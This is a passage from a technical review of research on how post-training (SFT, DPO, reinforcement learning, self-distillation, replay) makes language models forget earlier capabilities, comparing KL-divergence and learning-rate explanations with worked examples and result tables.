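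Qwen2.5 7B lost a much smaller share of what it initially knew during instruction tuning than BLOOMZ 7.1B did in the earlier experiment. Qwen2.5 7B lost 8.2% of all items, about a seventh of the 58.6% it originally knew. BLOOMZ 7.1B's MMLU score fell by a similar 7.5 points, but that was over 90% of its original margin above chance.

The worst losses came from training on mathematics or code alone, and some of them were failures to answer in the required format. Harmon and colleagues read the outputs and found that Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code reasoning put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. The Qwen2.5-Coder models also seemed to forget much more without solved examples to show them the format.

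Losses and gains also fell on different skills. The next table compares two models made from Llama 3.1 8B base and two made from Qwen2.5 32B base. Each cell gives the share of items lost, then the share gained.

| Skill | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 6.9 / 11.2 | 8.1 / 12.6 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 3.2 / 8.9 |
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.7 / 2.9 |
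| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 4.8 / 28.9 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 13.2 / 9.0 |
| Language | 10.4 / 8.9 | 10.4 / 12.1 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 7.9 / 9.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 9.4 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 6.3 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 / 19.3 | 3.3 / 35.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 6.4 / 19.3 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.2 / 13.8 |

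All four models lost far more than they gained in "culture", but that category has only two BBH tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes an object-counting task. The models lost much less in the liberal arts and science categories, which draw on many MMLU subjects.

The gains need some caution too. The base models answered MMLU questions without reasoning first, while the finished models could reason. That extra reasoning could explain part of the improvement in mathematics and science, and it may also have hidden some lost knowledge. Comparisons that start from a chat model avoid this problem. They show small losses after training on little data, but anything from 1.3% to 17.7% after training on a lot. (OpenMath2 doesn't clearly belong in this group, because its listed starting scores are those of the Llama base model.)

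### Losses beyond factual knowledge

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has stopped giving full answers or become worse at Thai. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore count any harmful drift in a model's behavior as forgetting. They use 28 benchmarks, some of them adapted, and sort the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when well prompted, including knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rephrased questions, unfamiliar topics and other languages.
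- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it refuses a request, how much it covers, and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use, citations and conversations of several turns.

The experiments used seven chat models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, trained on legal or medical data mixed with general data. One version of each had supervised finetuning (SFT) on 60,000 examples, another had direct preference optimization (DPO) on 126,000 preference pairs, and a third had SFT followed by DPO.

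After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points. Testing only on MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed the multilingual loss.

SFT caused the most drift. The table shows each family's average change after SFT on the legal data, but only where Thede and colleagues give figures for at least two families.

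| Capability | Group | Qwen 3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | – | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Unfamiliar topics | CAN | – | −6.3% | −1.9% |
| Attempting unclear requests | WILL | – | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Coverage of the expected answer | WILL | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | WILL | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
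| Following instructions | HOW | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Conversations of several turns | HOW | – | −16.6% | −10.2% |

The multilingual scores of the Llama models fell by as much as 29.4%. Drops in the "knowledge and skills" category came mainly from mathematics and code. Performance on reading a supplied text and staying faithful to it fell only slightly. The losses showed no consistent trend with model size, although smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources.

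DPO alone did less damage. Multilingual scores fell by about 9%, and answers became at most 6.7% shorter. DPO applied after SFT also reversed some of the damage. The Llama models' deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their coverage went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. But DPO alone lowered the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1%.

Thede and colleagues chose the learning rates so that the two methods would reach similar results in the new field. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, DPO did slightly better, with changes from roughly zero to +15.4%, compared with −0.7% to +9.6% for SFT. But SFT did better for all seven models on a test of causal claims in medical papers. The two methods also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

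Some of the largest changes in the table may not be harmful. A lawyer might prefer an answer that is a third shorter and has no emojis. The test of unclear requests cuts the question off the end of a long prompt and lowers the score if the model refuses to respond, though refusing may be reasonable in that case. Thede and colleagues accept that the value of such changes depends on the use, and report that many models with strong drift in WILL kept stable scores in CAN. The declines in multilingual ability and multi-turn conversation are harder to excuse.

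### Attempts to limit the drift

To test whether specialization caused the losses, Thede and colleagues took the three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and replaced the legal data with an equal amount of general data from Tulu 3, an open collection for post-training. Some capabilities held up better and others worse, with no overall advantage. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

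Luo and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from general data in their harsher setup. LLaMA 7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8% after training on the five tasks, but only to 30% when they mixed in 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca.

Thede and colleagues also tried merging, which combines the weights of the original and finetuned models. The closer the merged model was to the original, the more general capability it retained and the less it gained in law. None of the merging methods they tried on Llama 3.1 8B avoided this trade-off. Applying DPO to a merged model recovered some of the legal performance while keeping part of the general capability that merging had preserved. With LoRA, lower ranks and lower learning rates also preserved more general capability but led to smaller gains in law.

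Harmon and colleagues had less success with merging. Merging Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with OpenThinker3 produced models that repeated words and often never reached an answer, although a merge with the earlier OpenThinker 7B brought small overall gains. They suspect the weights of the models they paired had drifted too far apart, and note that other researchers often merge eight or more models instead of two.

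### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Harmon and colleagues mostly tested released models. A developer who sees that a training run has ruined a model will usually change the recipe and try again, so released models probably understate how much damage post-training can do. Thede and colleagues trained every model with the same fixed recipe, which is closer to what happens when a company adapts an open model to its own field.

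The studies also use similar terms for different things. In the first study, "instruction tuning" turns a base model, which has little instruction-following skill to lose, into a chat model. In CapTrack, it means further training of a finished chat model, which can lose habits that its developer worked hard to create. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting "moderate" when it affects 10% to 20% of all items, while Thede and colleagues use the word for a relative fall of 5% to 10%, so the same result can sound worse in CapTrack.

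The choice of models may also matter. All but three of the models in the first study descend from Qwen2.5, and Qwen was the most stable family in CapTrack, although CapTrack tested the newer Qwen 3. The difference between families appears modest in the first study, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of items after instruction tuning and Qwen2.5 7B lost 8.2%.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a gain can make up for a loss. CapTrack scores capabilities separately, so better legal reasoning can't offset worse Hindi. Within each benchmark, however, it compares average scores, so a newly correct answer offsets a newly wrong one. Harmon and colleagues count lost items without subtracting the gains. Llama 3.1 8B gained slightly more items than it lost in instruction tuning, so its average hardly changed, but by their count it lost about a fifth of the items it had originally answered correctly.

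## The case that training on text from elsewhere causes the loss

Several studies since September 2025 have found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised finetuning (SFT). Most attribute this to the source of the training text, which the model writes itself in reinforcement learning but usually not in SFT. On this account, training a model on its own text (on-policy training) changes its behavior little more than the new task requires, whereas SFT pulls the model toward the demonstrations even if it would hardly ever have written anything like them.

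### KL divergence and a worked example

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers *y*, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

The result is zero if P and Q are the same, and large if P often produces answers that are very unlikely under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL(P, Q) generally differs from KL(Q, P).

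Suppose a base model gets a question wrong with probability 0.6. It also has two ways of getting it right, a common one with probability 0.3 and a rare one with probability 0.1. A new model could drop the wrong answer and keep the two correct ones in their original 3:1 ratio, which gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its distance from the base model is

KL(new, base) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92

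Suppose every demonstration uses the rare correct answer and the model learns to imitate them perfectly. KL(new, base) is then ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both new models are always right, but the second is two and a half times as far from the base model, as measured by KL.

No model that is always right can get below 0.92 here. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves in general that the fully correct distribution closest to the base model is the one you get by sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers. It also proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

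One condition is that each update gets very close to its target. Ordinary training takes small steps, and the common correct answer gains probability faster than the rare one because the model samples it more often. In an idealized case with one adjustable score per answer, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. KL(new, base) is then about 1.02, compared with 2.16 for a model that gives the rare answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. In this example, reinforcement learning therefore ends up near the base model, though not as near as possible.

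### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions, and choosing the right call to a software tool. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question, with 64 answers per group and without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the score on the new task and the average score on six general tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

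As the new-task score rose, the general scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains on the task came with large losses in the general scores. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. For SFT on chemistry, the trade-off was much the same in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

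To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered the second task with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of labels were valid. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version was trained with 0 as the label for even and 1 for odd. Another used a mix of 0 and 4 for even and a mix of 1 and 5 for odd. A third, the "oracle", used the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior.

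On the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever method had trained the network. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while changes in weights or internal activations accounted for only 34% to 58%. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only way to avoid the loss. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

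Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On chemistry, they compared GRPO with a version that learned only from the model's correct answers, and SFT with a method that learned from both right and wrong answers by other models. The two on-policy methods behaved alike and stayed closer to the base model, while the two off-policy methods caused more forgetting.

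The evidence linking KL to forgetting is weaker for language models, where the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. The evidence also doesn't explain why changing how a model answers chemistry questions should affect its programming, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for this. Harder training could increase both KL and forgetting without one causing the other. Their lowest learning rate for SFT was 0.00001, so the results don't show the effect of lower rates.

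### How recent the model's own text has to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instructions like those in IFEval, MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must write an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They measured forgetting on the two tasks not used in training, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests.

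Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
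| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT had the largest drop in every row. On Countdown, GRPO also learned far more than SFT, so its better retention there didn't come from learning less. On a test of chat quality, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The zero win rate suggests that the model had stopped holding ordinary conversations, which is a different problem from knowing less.

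Removing GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison within groups, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO in most cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy text is the main protection against forgetting.

In "Self-SFT", the model wrote five answers to each question before finetuning, and the researchers then trained it on the correct ones. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tests after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's text and 0.3 after GRPO. The loss therefore can't be explained simply by the text coming from another model.

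This result is also hard to explain with the KL account. A model's own correct answers come from the closest correct distribution, which has a KL of 0.92 in the worked example. But Llama 3.2 1B still moved far from its starting point after Self-SFT, with a KL of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. The model probably learned the particular answers in its training set too well, because it saw the same few answers twice at a fairly high learning rate of 0.0001. An on-policy method keeps collecting new answers, so the model can't keep imitating a fixed set.

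Chen and colleagues found that the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model. In "Iterative-SFT", the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data, and ordinary SFT on these answers caused little or no forgetting. Scores on the new task were similar to or higher than those from SFT on the larger model's text. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

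### Which way round the KL goes

*Retaining by Doing* explains these results using KL from a target distribution instead of from the base model. SFT minimizes KL(target, new), called forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimizes KL(new, target), called reverse KL. Forward KL uses samples from the target, while reverse KL uses samples from the model in training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

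Researchers usually expect reverse KL to cause more forgetting than forward KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing any part of the target, so the model spreads out to cover all of it. Reverse KL allows the model to fit one part of the target and leave the rest uncovered. Chen and colleagues reproduced the expected result in a simulation that trained a single bell curve, initially placed over old material, to cover new material. When the curve covered 90% of the new material, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old material under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

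The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one already covering the old knowledge and the other free to move. Reverse KL shifted the free curve and left the old one mostly unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the second simulation more realistic because a language model has many separate ways of responding.

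The learning rate complicates this comparison. The model trained with forward KL lost the old material at a learning rate of 0.15, but the one trained with reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, the forward KL model had not learned the new material by the end of the run. The reverse KL model also began to forget when the new material was further from the old, so on-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting.

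### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a model that never gets a question right has nothing to learn from. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations instead. The method is called self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), and it relies on a model's ability to solve a problem after seeing a worked answer. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question. Another copy, the teacher, sees the question and a demonstration, with an instruction to respond in its own words. Training then repeats four steps:

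1. The student writes one answer to each question in the batch.
2. Both copies process the student's answer and compute probabilities for the next token at every position. The teacher doesn't write anything.
3. The training program computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

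Suppose the student has written the start of a tool call and gives "search" a probability of 0.8 and "weather" 0.2. The teacher, which is given the correct call, gives "search" 0.1 and "weather" 0.9. KL(student, teacher) is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36, and KL(teacher, student) is 1.15. Training to reduce either one makes "weather" more probable. Even if the student has already chosen "search", the program still compares the two copies at the next position, so the student also learns what to do after a mistake.

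The mathematical argument for SDFT uses KL(student, teacher), but Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with KL(teacher, student). The method is on-policy because the student writes the text, whichever direction of the KL is used. The teacher needs to be updated slowly toward the student, because a fixed teacher gave worse results and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

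The method works only if the teacher benefits from the demonstration without copying it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. KL(new, base) was 0.68 nats for the teacher, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT.

The table gives each method's score on the new task, followed by its average on the six general tests used in *RL's Razor*. "Repair" means SFT followed by on-policy training on general prompts, with the original model as the teacher. DFT is a form of SFT that reweights the demonstrations to imitate on-policy training.

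| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT with repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned the most and forgot the least on all three tasks. When one model learned the three tasks in a row, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT but quickly lost them with SFT.

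The averages overstate how much knowledge SFT removed. After SFT on chemistry, IFEval fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the average, while MMLU fell from 71.7 to 64.6. After SFT on tool use, MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. Shenfeld and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its new-task score alone, so an SFT run with slightly lower accuracy on the new task might have retained much more.

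They also trained models on answers written by the same teacher, to test whether the student had to write the training text itself. These models learned tool use better than models trained with ordinary SFT but worse than models trained with SDFT. The comparison covered only the new task, so it doesn't show how much of SDFT's retention comes from on-policy text.

SDFT can also teach new facts. The researchers trained the same model on questions about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining ended. The model answered 89% of test questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it answered 98% correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT.

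SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It worked poorly for training a model that doesn't write out its reasoning to start doing so. Student models also sometimes began their responses with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text.

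### Rewriting outside demonstrations

If training on demonstrations causes the loss because the model would be unlikely to write them, rewriting them in a form it would be more likely to write should reduce the loss, even with ordinary SFT. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) tests this with projection sampling, which starts from an expert's solution and gradually replaces it with a correct solution that the model is more likely to write.

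To make a change, the program cuts the current draft at a random point. The model sees the question, the expert's solution and the first part of the draft, and continues in its own words. The program then accepts the new draft with probability

min{ 1, [p(new draft)/p(old draft)] × [κ(old | new)/κ(new | old)] }

Here *p* is the probability of a draft under the base model without the expert's solution, and κ is the probability of going from one draft to the other in a single rewrite. If the two κ values are equal, the program always accepts a draft more probable than the old one, and half the time accepts one that is half as probable. With enough repetitions, and if every draft stays correct, the drafts would follow the base model's distribution of correct answers. Karan and colleagues used ten repetitions for each stretch of text.

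Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they compared this with ordinary SFT, SFT on a single rewrite, and self-distillation. The general average covers MMLU, GPQA (a set of hard science questions), and three mathematics tests.

| Training | Chemistry | General average | MMLU | Medicine | General average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 68.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| SFT | 61.8 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
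| SFT, single rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| SFT, projection sampling | 66.0 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 52.3 |

The chemistry results fit the theory well. The loss function and the kind of training were the same as in ordinary SFT, but changing the training text cut the average drop from 7.7 points to 1.1. A single rewrite achieved about half of this improvement.

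In the medical experiments, SFT on the original text cut the GSM8K mathematics score from 91.8% to 36.4%, and projection sampling avoided most of that loss. But projection sampling lowered MMLU by 16.4 points, more than twice as much as SFT did. This suggests that training on text closer to the model's own does not always protect general knowledge.

Self-distillation also did much worse here than in the original experiments. After medical training, MMLU scores fell by 13.4 points in Karan and colleagues' test but by only 0.2 in Shenfeld and colleagues', although both used the same model and medical data from the same project. Differences in how they trained the model or scored MMLU might explain the gap, but it makes both figures unreliable as estimates of how much general capability a model loses with self-distillation.

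### The model's own answers to old questions

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the data replayed from earlier tasks but not the new demonstrations. Ordinary replay reuses some of the reference answers from earlier tasks. In on-policy replay, the model answers the old questions itself after each task. The researchers add the best of these answers to the next task's data for ordinary SFT.

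One study trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in a row. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points with plain supervised finetuning. When replayed examples amounted to 1% of the new data, the drop was 4.3 points with ordinary replay and 2.3 with on-policy replay. These figures measure forgetting of the earlier finetuning tasks, not of general capability.

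SDFT had the smallest loss, 1.0 point, but it scored only 27.8 on summarizing meetings, compared with 59.2 for plain SFT. It apparently never learned that task well, so it had little to forget. This is further evidence that SDFT struggles with tasks that require a large change in behavior.

A further test replaced the model's best answers with its worst ones. Both sets were on-policy, but with 10% replay, the average loss was 0.7 points with the best answers and 3.5 with the worst. Ordinary replay lost 1.4 points, so good answers from elsewhere protected the model better than its own bad ones. This shows that on-policy text isn't enough by itself. *On-Policy Replay* attributes the difference to bad answers being less probable under the model, but that is an assumption here because this version of the method selected answers by task score instead of probability.

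### Doubts about KL as the explanation

*Retaining by Doing* found a much weaker correlation between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO stayed closer to the base model and forgot less, as expected, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the lower KL often forgot more. For Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's text had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9.

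In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model was further from the base model in KL than it had been after SFT, which would predict more forgetting, but it had kept more of its earlier abilities.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention heads, the small units that make up the attention component of each layer. By swapping the activity of individual heads, they identified 297 that the base model used to answer chemistry questions. The SFT model still used about 52% of these, and the reinforcement-learning model about 68%. They suggest that keeping such heads in use protects a model's general capability better than keeping its outputs similar to the base model's.

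The experiment used one small model and started reinforcement learning from the SFT version, so it shows the effect of reinforcement learning after SFT, not which method is better from the same start. The heads were ones used for chemistry, the new task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they also matter for programming or general knowledge. It does show that output KL alone can fail to predict forgetting.

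Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of self-distillation that doesn't depend on overall distance. They model reasoning as a route through a network of states, with many routine steps and a few essential ones. A hint gives the teacher only the essential steps, so self-distillation changes only the parameters for those steps. SFT on a complete solution also changes the parameters for routine steps, which other tasks share, so it can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

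The theory assumes that tasks can conflict only over routine steps and that the hints do not affect those steps, so much of the conclusion follows from these assumptions. Real demonstrations usually contain routine steps too. But the theory usefully distinguishes the necessary parts of an answer from the parts that the model could already handle. SFT could do harm by training on the latter, even if the former were needed.

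The studies also use "KL" for several different quantities. In the table, "new" means the finetuned model or, for *Finetuning with Sampling*, the rewritten training text.

| Work | Quantity | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor*, experiments | KL(base, new) | New-task questions |
| *RL's Razor*, proofs | KL(new, base) | New-task questions |
| *Retaining by Doing*, simulation | KL(target, new) for SFT, KL(new, target) for reinforcement learning | Artificial distributions |
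| *Retaining by Doing*, language models | KL(base, new) | 100 new-task questions |
| *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* | KL(new, base) | Tool-use questions |
| *Finetuning with Sampling* | KL(new, base) | Training questions |
| *On-Policy Replay* | KL(new, previous model) | Earlier tasks' questions |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | KL(base, new) | General tests |
| Uemura and Suzuki | KL(student, teacher) | The student's reasoning steps |

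The direction of the KL divergence can change its value a great deal. In the worked example, KL(base, new) is infinite for a model that never gives the wrong answer, because the base model sometimes does. If the new model still gives each abandoned answer 1% of the time, KL(base, new) is 2.09 for the model that keeps the original ratio and 3.25 for the one that imitates the rare answer. The two models rank in the same order as before. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.93.

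The choice of questions probably matters more. Drift on the new task is easy to measure and might predict forgetting elsewhere, while drift on general tests is closer to describing the forgetting itself. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that drift on the general tests didn't track losses on them. This is surprising, but it doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, which measured KL on the new task.

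### What the explanation predicts

If the source of the text causes the loss, changing the text should change how much a model forgets even when the learning rate, batch size and new-task gain stay the same. If aggressive training causes the loss, most of the difference should disappear once SFT uses suitable settings.

The KL version predicts more specifically that outside text should do little harm if the model might well have written it, and that on-policy training should do harm if it moves the model far enough from its starting point. It also implies that two models with the same new-task gain and the same KL should forget equally, whatever text they trained on. The MMLU results for Qwen2.5 1.5B count against a strict form of this claim.

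Some of the embedding experiments fit the version based on KL better than the one based on on-policy text. GRACE trained models on their own rationales and preserved nearly all their general capability, as both versions would predict. SemPA's preference training used sentences the model hadn't written, yet Llama 3 8B lost only 0.25 points on MMLU. SemPA's loss function discourages large changes from the original model, so a small KL could explain this result.

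The generation-only models in *ULME* are harder for the KL account to explain. They went through ordinary SFT on prepared answers, with no such safeguard, and none lost more than 0.7 points on MMLU. The account can explain this only if those answers were already close to what the Qwen models would have written. Measuring the answers' probability under the original models would show whether they were.

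## The case that learning rate and batch size cause most of the loss

In several experiments where researchers attributed forgetting to outside text, they ran SFT at a fairly high learning rate or chose its settings by the new-task score alone. When other researchers used gentler settings, in some cases on the same models and data, SFT preserved most of the model's general capability, often with a similar new-task gain.

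### What the two settings do

The learning rate, written η, sets how far the weights move at each step. The batch size is the number of examples averaged to compute the gradient, which gives the direction of the step. A larger batch makes this direction less noisy but means fewer steps for the same number of passes through the data.

Two passes over a dataset of 4,046 examples take about 506 steps with a batch size of 16 and about 126 with a batch size of 64. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight that always moved in the same direction could therefore travel about 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, and about 0.006 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64. The two runs can move the weights nearly the same distance, but the second takes a quarter as many steps, each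 five times as large, so it has fewer chances to correct the direction of its updates.

New-task scores usually rise with the learning rate up to a point and then level off, while general capability keeps falling. Where the scores are level, chance largely determines which setting scores highest. An experimenter who looks only at new-task scores can therefore pick a model that scores a point or two higher but has lost much of its general capability.

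### Lower rates with similar gains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained models on MedCalc, about 10,000 examples in which the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical score. They trained for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the best MedCalc score. Each cell below gives the MedCalc score, then the average on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval (without HumanEval for Gemma). TALR is their variant of SFT.

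| Model | SFT at 0.000001 | SFT at 0.000005 | TALR at 0.000001 | TALR at 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 | 48.1 / 64.8 | 50.7 / 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 | 48.9 / 78.8 | 58.3 / 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 | 53.4 / 71.5 | 53.5 / 34.3 |
| Average | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |

With ordinary SFT, raising the learning rate fivefold added 2.4 points on MedCalc but took 31 points off the general tests. Gemma's MedCalc score also fell slightly.

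Lin and colleagues found the same pattern on a shopping dataset when the training answers included written reasoning. The model's task was to judge how well a product matches a search. When the answers were only labels, the higher learning rate did about as little harm as the lower one. Higher rates also did less harm on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU than on tests with written answers.

The learning rate can also be too low. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on 395,000 mathematics examples did best at a rate of 0.000005, while a rate of 0.0000005 limited its performance in mathematics.

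### Why shorter steps might do less damage

Lin and colleagues explain their results by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log *p* units to encode, so forgetting shows up as an increase in the average code length of old text. Suppose finetuning has to shorten the code for the new data by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under their assumptions, the increase for old text is at most

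k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. If Δ is 2, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 for λ = 0.1 and 0.24 for λ = 0.02. Smaller steps lower the limit, but never below k₁Δ, which is 0.2 here. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a run with larger steps will forget more. The proof also replaces real training with idealized updates that blend the model's probabilities with those of the new data.

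A second result is that, for a given amount of acceptable forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where *s* is the average number of hard tokens in an example. Hard tokens are those to which the model assigns low probability. Removing three quarters of them would double the safe step. This could explain why the learning rate could be higher when training on bare labels, since a label has few tokens of any kind.

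TALR, short for token-adaptive loss reweighting, follows from this idea. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight

w = p^(1/τ)

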